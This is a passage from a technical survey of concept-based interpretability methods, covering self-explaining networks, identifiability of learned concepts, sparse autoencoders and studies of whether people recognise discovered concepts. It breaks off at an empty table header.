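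Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, worked with street scenes, in which the task is to decide whether a car can go forward, stop or turn left or right. Their model uses contrastive learning, which makes the concept values of related images similar and those of unrelated images different. Images that call for the same driving action count as related. The model also compares each scene with a copy in which white noise covers everything except the detected objects and a small margin around them. A further penalty is

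Σⱼ(1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λΣⱼ≠ₖRⱼₖ²

where Rⱼₖ measures how closely concept j in the original scenes matches concept k in the masked copies. The first sum encourages a concept to respond to the objects that remain visible, and the second discourages different concepts from duplicating each other.

C-SENN's average F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.618 across the four actions. An earlier SENN variant by the same researchers scored 0.539, and a bottleneck with labelled concepts scored 0.610. C-SENN's concepts overlapped little with each other, but they correlated little with the dataset's 21 human labels, such as "green light". Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such concepts could offer new insights, giving as examples the right side of each object, which might be useful for turning right, and the foot of each object. The low correlation could equally mean that people would not use these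 concepts. The researchers judged the concepts from saliency maps without asking anyone else, and thought progress would require working with psychologists.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, question whether an autoencoder is suitable for learning concepts from photographs. Rebuilding an image works for handwritten digits, where a given stroke usually appears in the same place. Photographs vary too much in their arrangement to be rebuilt from a short list of present and absent concepts. For photographs, their model BotCL therefore compares pairs of images. It assigns +1 to each concept that is present and −1 to each that is absent, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If two images agree on four of five concepts, the total is 3. The penalty for this pair is about 0.05 if the images belong to the same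 class and 3.05 if they do not.

Two further penalties make the image regions that activate one concept similar to each other and different from those that activate other concepts. An attention map shows where in the image each concept appears. BotCL applies the same weights to every image, so unlike a SENN, it has a global rule for getting from concepts to an answer.

BotCL classified 74.0 percent of the bird photographs correctly with this pairwise training and 69.3 percent when it had to rebuild the images instead. SENN reached 64.2 percent. On digits, BotCL could rebuild the image, so Wang and colleagues could check what a concept meant by switching that concept off. Without the concept for the lower part of a 9's vertical stroke, the rebuilt image looked like a 0. This is stronger evidence of a concept's meaning than a set of similar-looking prototypes, because it shows what the concept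 contributes to the image.

### From photographs to drawings

A concept such as "round face" should apply to both a drawing and a photograph of a clock. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, tested whether concepts carry over in this way. They trained models on many images of one kind and a few of another, then tested them on the second kind. They measured the overlap between two images of the same class by dividing the number of concepts that both contain by the number that at least one contains. If one image has concepts 1, 2 and 3 and the other has 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5.

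SENN's average overlap was between 0.61 and 0.81 on digits, but only between 0.21 and 0.31 on two collections of pictures of objects such as clocks and bags. DiSENN did no better overall. It was also less accurate than SENN in all 21 tests that moved from one kind of picture to another for objects or vehicles. Sinha and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to the difficulty of using DiSENN's autoencoder on larger datasets.

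Their own model learns to give similar concept values to altered copies of the same image. Training also moves each image's concept values towards the average for its class, calculated across both kinds of picture. This raised the overlap on the object pictures to between 0.47 and 0.71, about the same as BotCL's. When the model was transferred from art to clip art, its accuracy was 58.7 percent, compared with 52.5 for SENN and 54.0 for an ordinary network.

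The overlap score is a weak test of whether concepts are meaningful to people. Both BotCL and the new model are trained directly for similarity within a class, and a concept that only detected "alarm clock" would score perfectly. Two pictures of a chair from different angles might reasonably show different concepts, which would lower the score. Accuracy on new kinds of picture is more convincing evidence that the concepts generalize. Sinha and colleagues also found a concept shared by alarm clocks and rotary telephones, both of which have round faces, but they identified it themselves and did not ask other people.

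### Asking people

Wang and colleagues asked people about BotCL's concepts and found a recognition rate of 82.5 percent on one dataset and 87.4 percent on another. This suggests that most of the concepts showed a visible pattern, but we can't tell from one model's rates whether its concepts are clearer than a SENN's.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model called LCBM and compares it with SENN. LCBM gives each concept an on-or-off value and a list of 128 numbers with further detail. For the concept "vehicle", the list might record colour and size. The model calculates each concept's weight from its list, so the weights differ between images, as they do in a SENN. On a dataset with 200 classes and only 30 concepts, LCBM reached 57.8 percent accuracy, about the same as an ordinary network,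 while SENN reached 38.2 percent. The extra numbers make this accuracy possible, but they also make the explanation less complete, because a reader can see that "vehicle" is on without seeing the details that determined its weight.

In a user study, 72 people answered 18 questions each, half about LCBM and half about BotCL. They had to find the one image that didn't belong to a concept, choose another image that did, and name the concept in one or two words. Compared with BotCL, their accuracy with LCBM was up to 25 percent higher at finding the image that didn't belong and up to 64 percent higher at choosing the one that did. The names they gave were also more alike. The questions used only the images that activated each concept most strongly, so the study did not test whether people understood images that activated a concept less strongly.

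The study did not include SENN, but De Santis and colleagues did compare all three models with human labels. They paired each labelled concept with the learned concept that fitted best and calculated an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Digits, odd or even | Sums of two digits | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
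| BotCL, trained on pairs | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

SENN matched the labels better than BotCL on every dataset, even though Wang and colleagues' participants had recognised most of BotCL's concepts. Matching the labels is therefore not the same as being understandable. In both digit tasks, for example, the labelled concepts are the digits, so a network that had learned clear strokes would match the labels poorly.

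Some recent methods use language models to make concepts easier to understand. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), language models rate how comprehensible a text classifier's concepts are, and these ratings guide its training. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) starts with concepts in ordinary language, proposed by a model that processes both images and text. Training favours concepts that describe an image well and distinguish it from others. In medical images, these concepts revealed misleading visual cues and helped the researchers build a more robust classifier. When concepts are expressed in words, readers don't have to guess their names from prototypes, but people still have to check that the words fit the images.

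## Can unlabelled data determine the right concepts?

A SENN's concepts often overlap or lack an obvious name. This may come from poor training, which more data or a better network could fix, but it may also happen because many sets of concepts fit the training data equally well. In that case, training picks one set largely by chance, and a good fit doesn't make that set meaningful. Concepts are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine a single set, up to order and scale. Order and scale don't matter because they are arbitrary. For example, the slant of a digit could be listed as the first concept or the second, and measured in degrees or another unit.

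### Two pairs of concepts that fit equally well

Suppose two independent factors, stroke width c₁ and slant c₂, produce images of a handwritten digit. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now replace them with

a = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and b = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. A digit with width 1 and slant 1 now has a = 1.41 and b = 0. Each new concept mixes width and slant, so widening the strokes raises both a and b.

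Nothing in the data reveals the switch. Like the original concepts, the new concepts a and b are independent and normal with variance 1. A decoder can compute c₁ as (a + b)/√2 and c₂ as (a − b)/√2 before it draws the image, so the reconstruction error is the same. Rotating the axes by any other angle also works, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

The explanations do change. Suppose the score for a class is 3c₁ + c₂. For the digit above, width contributes 3 points and slant 1. In terms of the new concepts, the same score is 2.83a + 1.41b, so a contributes all 4 points and b contributes none. SENN's training objective does not distinguish between these explanations. The predictions are the same, and so are the slopes that the stability penalty compares. The sparsity penalty is also the same on average, because a and b are distributed exactly like c₁ and c₂.

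Concepts that are either present or absent can have a similar problem if their effect on the data is random. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to images of digits. Suppose half of all images contain a loop. A concept might be present in half of the images and always produce a loop, or it might be present in three quarters of them and produce a loop two times out of three. Both explanations predict the same data. But if an image has no loop, the concept is certainly absent under the first explanation and has a 50 percent chance of being present under the second.

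### The impossibility theorem

The problem is not limited to normal distributions, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved. Their theorem assumes at least two independent factors z, with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which

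- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z, almost everywhere.

A method that uses only the images cannot determine whether z or f(z) generated them. If its concepts separate the entries of z, they mix the entries of f(z).

One such function converts each factor to the normal scale, rotates the axes and converts back. Suppose width and slant are independent percentiles, spread evenly from 0 to 100. A digit at the 84th percentile for both has a value of 1 for each on the normal scale. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives 1.41 and 0, which are the 92nd and 50th percentiles. The new percentiles are also independent and evenly spread.

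More data would not help, since the theorem holds even with infinitely many images. But the theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it ignores any structure that real data may have, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. The paper adds that some models may naturally arrive at the right factors. Whether they do depends on assumptions about both the model and the data.

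Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test the assumptions built into the methods of the time. They combined six kinds of variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE that DiSENN later used, with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The images were generated from known factors such as shape, size and position, so the researchers could score how well each model separated them. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in these scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random seed, so a model with a poor setting could outscore one with a good setting if it had a luckier seed.

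They also found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error, for example, showed no clear relation to the scores. Settings that had scored well did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 80.7 percent of trials on the same dataset and measure, but in only 59.3 percent on a different dataset. These results come from 2018 methods tested on mostly simple, artificial images. Later work has looked for assumptions under which recovery is possible.

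### Factors that are not normal, or are rarely active

In the rotation example, the bell curve hides the mixing. Suppose instead that width and slant are each either 1 or −1, with equal probability:

| Width | Slant | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The mixed concepts are no longer independent, because in every case exactly one of them is zero. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for independent combinations, would not select them. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) apply this result to explanations fitted after training. They assume that a network's activations are an invertible linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of which is normally distributed. Any linear transformation that makes the outputs independent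 then recovers the factors up to order and scale. The mixture must be linear, since the percentile trick uses a nonlinear transformation.

The table also shows how a sparsity penalty can favour the wrong concepts. The absolute values of width and slant always add up to 2, while those of a and b add up to 1.41, so a penalty on total activity would favour the mixed pair, a and b. A sparsity penalty like SENN's helps to find the true concepts only if those concepts are sparse.

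If they are, there are stronger results, many about sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that data can determine the smallest set of features that explains them, even if nobody knows how many there are. Among other conditions, each example must contain only a few features, and the features' directions must be nearly perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder can fully recover the true features in the extreme case where hardly any example has more than one active feature.

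Even the right dictionary may not determine which concepts an activation contains. Suppose a dictionary has the entries "width" (1, 0), "slant" (0, 1) and "both" (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) equals 2 × width + 1 × slant, and also 1 × width + 1.41 × both. Each version uses two entries, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that such ambiguity can remain even when every training run finds the same dictionary.

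They also give conditions that nearly remove it. For the entries active in any two examples, the dictionary D must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for all values z of those entries. Here δ is zero if the entries are perpendicular, but "width" and "both" alone already require a δ of 0.71. Concepts must also occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together. If two sparse autoencoders meet these conditions and rebuild the activations accurately, they have nearly the same dictionary and the same concept values, up to order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero along with the reconstruction error.

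On artificial data made from 4,096 known concepts, two runs of a modified sparse autoencoder agreed almost perfectly on which concepts were active. Their overlap was 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the standard version. On activations from a real language model, the modified version was no more consistent than the standard one, which the researchers attribute mainly to the difficulty of training the modified version.

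### How the factors shape the image

Assuming that factors are independent is often unrealistic, since pictures of jack-o'-lanterns, for instance, usually have dark backgrounds. Leemann and colleagues therefore propose assumptions about how factors affect an image instead of how often they occur together. In the simplest version, each factor changes a separate set of pixels, though the sets may differ between images. The encoder must encode the factors as a linear mixture and must not respond to changes that no factor could cause. An analyst can then recover the factors, however strongly they correlate, by finding directions that respond to separate parts of the image.

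The colours of a bird's head and wings might meet this condition, but stroke width and slant do not, because both change pixels along the edges of the same stroke. A second version allows such overlap if the effects are perpendicular, meaning the products of their changes to each pixel add up to zero. It also requires the relative strength of the effects to vary between images. Otherwise, an analyst could just as well divide the sky into "upper sky" and "lower sky" as into "left sky" and "right sky".

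Leemann and colleagues tested these methods on computer-drawn scenes with correlated factors. The method based on separate pixels matched the true factors best in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one case it raised the score from 0.50 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. But for a classifier trained on uncorrelated factors, ICA scored 0.65 and the new method only 0.37. An analyst therefore has to judge which assumption fits the data, because a method's guarantee holds only if its assumption does.

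Another useful assumption is that the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that small changes in the concepts cause changes of similar size in the image. This excludes the percentile trick, which stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, consider networks whose final outputs are the same on every training run. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the concepts from two runs differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most

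constant × √(2L + L²)

The square root is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so making the decoder ten times closer to distance-preserving lowers the limit only about threefold. ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation if the concepts are suitably non-normal. With this recipe, an ordinary autoencoder matched the best specialised methods on artificial benchmarks, which is more hopeful than the 2018 result. In microscope images of cells, the recipe separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches.

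Earlier work often failed to distinguish two properties of learned concepts. Concepts are statistically identifiable if every training run finds the same ones, and structurally identifiable if those concepts match the factors that generated the data. Researchers can test the first property by training a model twice and comparing the concepts. Establishing the second requires a further assumption about the unknown process that generated the data, because a model could find the same wrong concepts every time.

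### Data in which the factors vary separately

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. Data from several environments or classes can supply such cases. Suppose width and slant both have variance 1 among images of a 1, but among images of a 7 width has variance 4 and slant still has variance 1. Among the 7s, the mixed concepts a and b have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so a method that requires concepts to be independent within each class can reject a and b. A difference in average width alone would not help, because a and b would still be independent within each class.

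Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) use the prediction target in this way in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*. They first show that predicting the target is not enough by itself, because a variational autoencoder can reach the best possible accuracy with concepts that mix the true factors. Their model, CLAP, adds a second encoder that receives the correct labels during training. The two encoders share a decoder, which pushes them towards the same concepts. New images require only the encoder that works without labels.

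CLAP's guarantee assumes that the predictive factors are independent and normally distributed within each class, that their distribution changes enough between classes, and that a simple classifier can make the best possible predictions from them. With unlimited, noise-free data, CLAP then recovers these factors up to order and scale, even if their number is unknown. A SENN also trains with class labels, but it uses them only to check its predictions, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

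On three sets of artificial images, CLAP was more than 99 percent accurate, and changing one learned concept visibly changed one true factor. It recovered the factors less well when only one label was available. The prototypes for a single SENN concept varied in shape, colour and camera angle, which Taeb and colleagues took as a sign that SENN had mixed the factors. This is weak evidence, because even a perfect "size" concept would have prototypes of different colours. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP found separate concepts that seemed to describe the shapes of the heart and lungs, but nobody knows the true factors for these images.

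Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume that the factors are independent within each class, that they determine the image through a smooth, reversible function, and that the model uses no more links between classes and concepts than necessary. They do not assume a particular distribution or formula for the factors. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from all the shark concepts, and "predator" and "sleek body" from both turtle concepts. Separating "predator" from "sleek body" would require another class with only one of them. Under the paper's assumptions, if the classes vary enough, every concept that depends on class can be identified, up to order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling. *Concept Modulation Models*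 (2026) extends this line of work by studying what known attributes reveal about concepts under attributes absent from the training data.

Pairs of related images can also help. Suppose two images both have width 1, but slant is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The mixed concepts then change from (1.41, 0) to (0, 1.41). Both change although only slant did, so a method that assumes a single change can reject the mixed concepts. Taeb and colleagues note that methods using pairs with shared factors can identify those factors, but someone has to obtain the pairs. Video may provide them naturally.

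A few concept labels would resolve the rotation example. Exact values of width and slant for two suitable images are enough to undo any linear mixture of the two concepts, and k concepts require k such images. In practice, mixtures are rarely linear and labels are rarely exact, so methods need more. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) discusses one example, GlanceNets, which combine a variational autoencoder with a moderate number of concept labels.

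### A recovered factor and a human concept

Even a method that recovers every factor may not produce concepts that people understand. A ripe apple looks the way it does because of biological processes that most people could not describe. People go by its redness, which does not cause the apple's appearance but is easy to see and useful to know. A colour-blind person may also be unable to see a factor that does affect the image. Marconato and colleagues therefore distinguish the factors that generate data from the concepts a particular person uses, and regard interpretability as successful communication between that person and the model.

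Marconato and colleagues describe this communication as a game of transferring names. The user has a knob for each of their own concepts and can watch the model's concept values while turning it. The user can transfer the name "slant" to one of these values if it responds only to the slant knob and, on average, keeps moving in one direction as the knob turns. They call a model's concepts aligned with the user's if all of the model's concepts pass this test.

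Separating the factors satisfies only the first half of the test. Suppose a concept takes the values 5, 1, 9 and 2 for digits with slants of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees. The concept depends only on slant, but a reader who took a higher value to mean a greater slant would often be wrong. Recovery up to order and scale rules out this scrambling, but people may still have no word for the recovered factor. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests that new words may then be necessary, and warns against projecting familiar human concepts onto an unfamiliar structure.

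People also do not always need the original factors. A user can follow an object's position equally well through horizontal and vertical coordinates or through two diagonal ones, although the diagonal ones are mixtures, just like a and b. Marconato and colleagues accept such mixtures within a group of closely related concepts. A mixture of unrelated concepts, such as nose shape and sky colour, would be much harder to follow.

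Images alone cannot determine which concepts are right for a given user. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Marconato and colleagues conclude that both learning and measuring alignment require some labels, ideally from the person who will read the explanations. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) use existing labels for a more modest check, treating a discovered dictionary as more plausible if a few of its entries can together reproduce concepts that people have labelled.

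Perfect alignment is unnecessary, because people communicate despite small differences in what they mean, and only the concepts that appear in explanations have to match. Separating the factors first can also greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed to name them. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching a model's internal values to a user's k yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2ᵏ labelled examples if the model has mixed the concepts, but only about k if they are already aligned. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples compared with about ten.

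## How do newer methods discover concepts, and do people recognise them?

A SENN has to learn its concepts while it learns its task. Most newer methods instead look for concepts in the activations of a trained network, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each input. Researchers then have to show separately that the network uses these concepts and that people understand them.

### Splitting activations into concepts

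Rocchi and colleagues point out that most of these methods solve the same problem. Put the activations in a table A, with one row for each input (an image, part of an image or a word) and one column for each unit of the layer. The methods look for two other tables whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of the dictionary D is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space. Each row of Z holds one input's concept values, called codes. All the methods minimise ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and ZD, but they put different constraints on Z and D.

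Suppose a layer has three units and the dictionary has two concepts, stripes = (2, 0, 1) and grass = (0, 1, 1). Three small crops from photographs then look like this:

| Crop | Code for stripes | Code for grass | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank | 2 | 0 | (4, 0, 2) |
| Lawn | 0 | 3 | (0, 3, 3) |
| Zebra in a meadow | 1 | 2 | (2, 2, 3) |

The activations in the last row are 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1). The third unit responds to both stripes and grass, so nobody could interpret it alone, but the factorisation separates the two. An algorithm sees only the activations and has to find the codes and the dictionary. What it finds depends on its constraint:

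- **ACE** assigns each piece of an image to exactly one concept. With two concepts, the meadow crop joins the lawn, because their activations are closer, and its stripes disappear from the explanation.
- **ICE**, as Rocchi and colleagues summarise it, requires the concepts to be perpendicular directions. Stripes and grass are not perpendicular. If the stripes direction stayed as it is, the second direction could be (−0.4, 1, 0.8), and the lawn would then get a code of 0.6 for stripes that it does not have.
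- **CRAFT** allows no negative numbers in the codes or the dictionary. In this example, that leaves only the factorisation in the table, apart from order and scale.
- **Archetypal analysis** requires each concept to be a weighted average of real activations. It could use the flank and the lawn as its two concepts, and describe the meadow crop as half of the flank plus two thirds of the lawn.
- **A sparse autoencoder** limits how many concepts can be active at once, but usually has many more concepts than the layer has units. With a limit of two, the table is a valid solution. With a limit of one, the meadow crop needs a third concept of its own, "striped animal on grass".

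A constraint can also be less useful when the data never show a concept on its own. If every crop showed some stripes and some grass, many non-negative dictionaries would fit equally well. Archetypal analysis would have to build its concepts from those mixed crops, so even its purest "stripes" concept would contain some grass.

### From image segments to sparse autoencoders

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced ACE and applied it to 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. For each class, ACE takes 50 images and cuts each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, records the activations and groups similar segments. It then discards segments that fit their group poorly, such as a patch of grass that appears in only one picture of a police van.

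In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that ACE has to fill the area around each segment with a neutral value, which may affect the activations. CRAFT uses ordinary crops instead, because many networks are already trained on crops. Near the output, a classifier's activations for different parts of the same object tend to merge, so a concept found there may be an unreadable mixture. To address this, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest values for such a concept and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

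In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the classification. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt" and "ski pants", which suggests that the network treated the astronaut's suit as the clothing of someone clearing snow.

*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) presents MAGE, which groups something closer to the columns of A, whereas ACE groups the rows. MAGE records which patch of each image activates a unit most, and treats units that respond to the same places across many images as one concept. This describes the network's units across a whole dataset, but a unit that responds to both stripes and grass still has to belong to a single group.

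Sparse autoencoders have become the most common of these methods for language models. An encoder computes the codes z from an activation x in one step, a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, and training in the standard version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the codes and λ sets how strongly training favours sparse codes. The TopK version replaces this penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the K highest codes and setting the others to zero. The dictionaries are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some with 73,728 entries on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which is 32 entries for every unit. Nobody can inspect that many entries by hand, so researchers often leave the naming to another model.

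### Giving a concept a name

For ACE and CRAFT, people name each concept by looking at the segments or crops with the highest values. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the automatic procedure used for language models so that it works on images. The method divides each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model describes the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. A language model then reads the captions from five images that strongly activate an entry, along with the entry's value for each patch, and describes what the active patches have in common.

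A language model then tests this description by using it to predict the entry's values on ten other images, five that activate the entry strongly and five chosen at random. The correlation between predicted and true values is the entry's autointerpretability score. In one test, shuffling the captions between patches lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the patches show. A low score may mean that the entry has no clear meaning, that the captions leave out the relevant detail, or that the language model described the pattern badly.

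### Measuring a concept's effect on the answer

Even if people can name a concept, the network may not use it. ACE checks this with TCAV, which measures how often a small step towards the concept raises the score of a class. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

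Fel and colleagues argue that TCAV relies on the network's slopes, which are noisy. CRAFT instead multiplies each code by a random number m between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It then calculates a total Sobol index for each concept i:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all m except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the network's output, and the numerator is the average variance that remains in Y when only concept i varies. If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If Y = m₁ × m₂, each concept has an index of 0.57, and the two add up to more than 1 because both include the concepts' interaction. The index has no sign, so a concept that counts against an answer can score as high as one that counts for it, whereas a SENN's contributions show this difference directly.

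Researchers can also change a single concept and observe the effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied CLIP, a network that relates images to text and supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Changing the value of one dictionary entry could make LLaVA mention something that was not in the image, or stop it from mentioning something that was. This shows that the entry can influence the answer, but not how much it contributes when its value is left unchanged, since the inserted value may be far higher than any that occurs naturally.

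### How much do the concepts leave out?

A list of concepts may be accurate as far as it goes and still omit most of what the network relies on. Completeness measures how much of the network's accuracy the concepts preserve by themselves. To allow for guessing, it can be written as

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (full accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network that distinguishes two classes is right 90 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the time when it receives only the concepts. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the completeness of the concepts is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.5, which means they preserve half of what the network has learned beyond guessing.

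*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* reports a related test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Showing the network only the segments from a class's five most important concepts gave about 80 percent of its original accuracy. Removing those segments made the network misclassify more than 80 percent of the images it had classified correctly.

The researchers also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 percent of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 percent for over half of the classes. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. The network therefore often needs only the parts of an object, in any arrangement, to recognise it.

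Completeness does not measure whether concepts are meaningful, however. Mixing two concepts by rotating them, as with stroke width and slant, preserves all their information, so the mixtures are just as complete. A complete set of concepts can also have incomplete descriptions. One test for this is to replace an autoencoder's true codes with codes that a person or language model predicts from the descriptions, and see whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that their own earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

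### Do the examples belong together?

Studies of discovered concepts give people different tasks, such as judging whether a concept's examples belong together, naming the concept, or predicting what the network will do. Participants who can do one of these tasks may still be unable to do the next.

Researchers usually test whether examples belong together by adding one that doesn't and asking people to find it. For ACE, 30 people tried to find the odd image among six, in 15 questions about discovered concepts and 15 about human-labelled concepts. They were right 99 percent of the time for the discovered concepts and 97 percent for the labelled ones.

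CRAFT's concepts did less well in a similar test with five crops. The 36 participants with expertise in machine learning found the odd one out 70 percent of the time, and the 37 without it 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With sub-concepts from an earlier layer, these figures rose to 75 and 67 percent, though the improvement for experts may have been due to chance. These results do not show that ACE's concepts are clearer, because the odd crop in the CRAFT study came from the same class as the others. Participants had to tell one part of a parachute from another, for example. ACE also discards badly fitting segments before anyone sees them.

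For sparse autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose tested 56 entries from a small language model. Each question showed four short texts that activated an entry and one that did not. Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves and found the odd text 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They scored over 80 percent on a third of the entries and under 30 percent on one in seven. Most people would probably do worse, since Paulo and Belrose study these autoencoders for a living. On a smaller set of 40 entries, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87, so they largely agreed on which entries were clear.

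The CLIP study asked 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on a single thing. Their choices agreed 79 percent of the time with an automatic measure, the monosemanticity score, which averages the similarity between images and gives more weight to those that activate the entry strongly. Agreement was only 56 percent when the two sets had nearly equal scores, and 94 percent when their scores were far apart. The score is therefore useful for separating clear entries from muddled ones, but not for ranking entries of similar quality.

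Two people can also answer an odd-one-out question correctly but disagree about what the concept is. In one question from the LCBM user study by De Santis and colleagues, the odd image was the only one showing a bird and also the only one showing an animal with a black coat. One participant could choose it because it showed a bird, and another because of the black coat.

### Can people name the concept?

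In another part of the ACE study, 30 people chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, then described their choice in one word. They chose the concept 96 percent of the time. On average, 56 percent used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 percent of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

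That is reasonable agreement for a one-word answer with no options to choose from, but much lower than the 99 percent for finding the odd one out. The difference between "person" and "face" can matter, because someone who thinks the concept is "person" will expect it to respond to a figure seen from behind.

A stricter test is whether people can use a concept's name to predict when it will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two entries of an image autoencoder and then rate how strongly parts of new images would activate them. Most recognised the entries as "branches" and "water". Their ratings correlated with the true activations at 0.51 on average for branches and 0.63 for water. The language model reached 0.66 and 0.88, although it saw only captions. Recognising a concept is evidently not enough to predict accurately how strongly a given image patch will activate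 it.

The study also compared the model's scores with the participants' scores on 14 images. The correlation was 0.62, but with so few images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. People could name two entries, but that is weak evidence about the thousands that nobody checked.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to describe the entries of a sparse autoencoder, used a test that depends less on fine judgement. Three people each read the descriptions of 50 entries and chose which of two texts with similar meanings would activate each entry. A vague description such as "legal language" would not have helped them choose between two contracts. They chose correctly more often with SAEExplainer's descriptions than with those of other methods.

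Paulo and Belrose consider an entry interpretable if people can intuitively tell which examples activate it, even if they cannot put the pattern into words. This is sensible for textures and shapes, which people often recognise more easily than they describe. But an explanation that mentions such a concept has to include examples, and the reader has to work out what they have in common.

### Do concepts help people predict the model?

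If people understand how a network decides, they should be able to predict its answers to new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers to seven new images without explanations. An explanation's usefulness score is these participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw the same images and answers without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanation did not help.

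The test has three tasks. In the first, a network distinguishes huskies from wolves but relies on the background, such as snow. In the second, it distinguishes two families of plants by their leaves, which most people cannot do. The third uses photographs of two kinds of fox, and the network is wrong about half of the ones that participants see. Colin and colleagues tested only heatmaps, but Fel and colleagues later used the same test for ACE and CRAFT:

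| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
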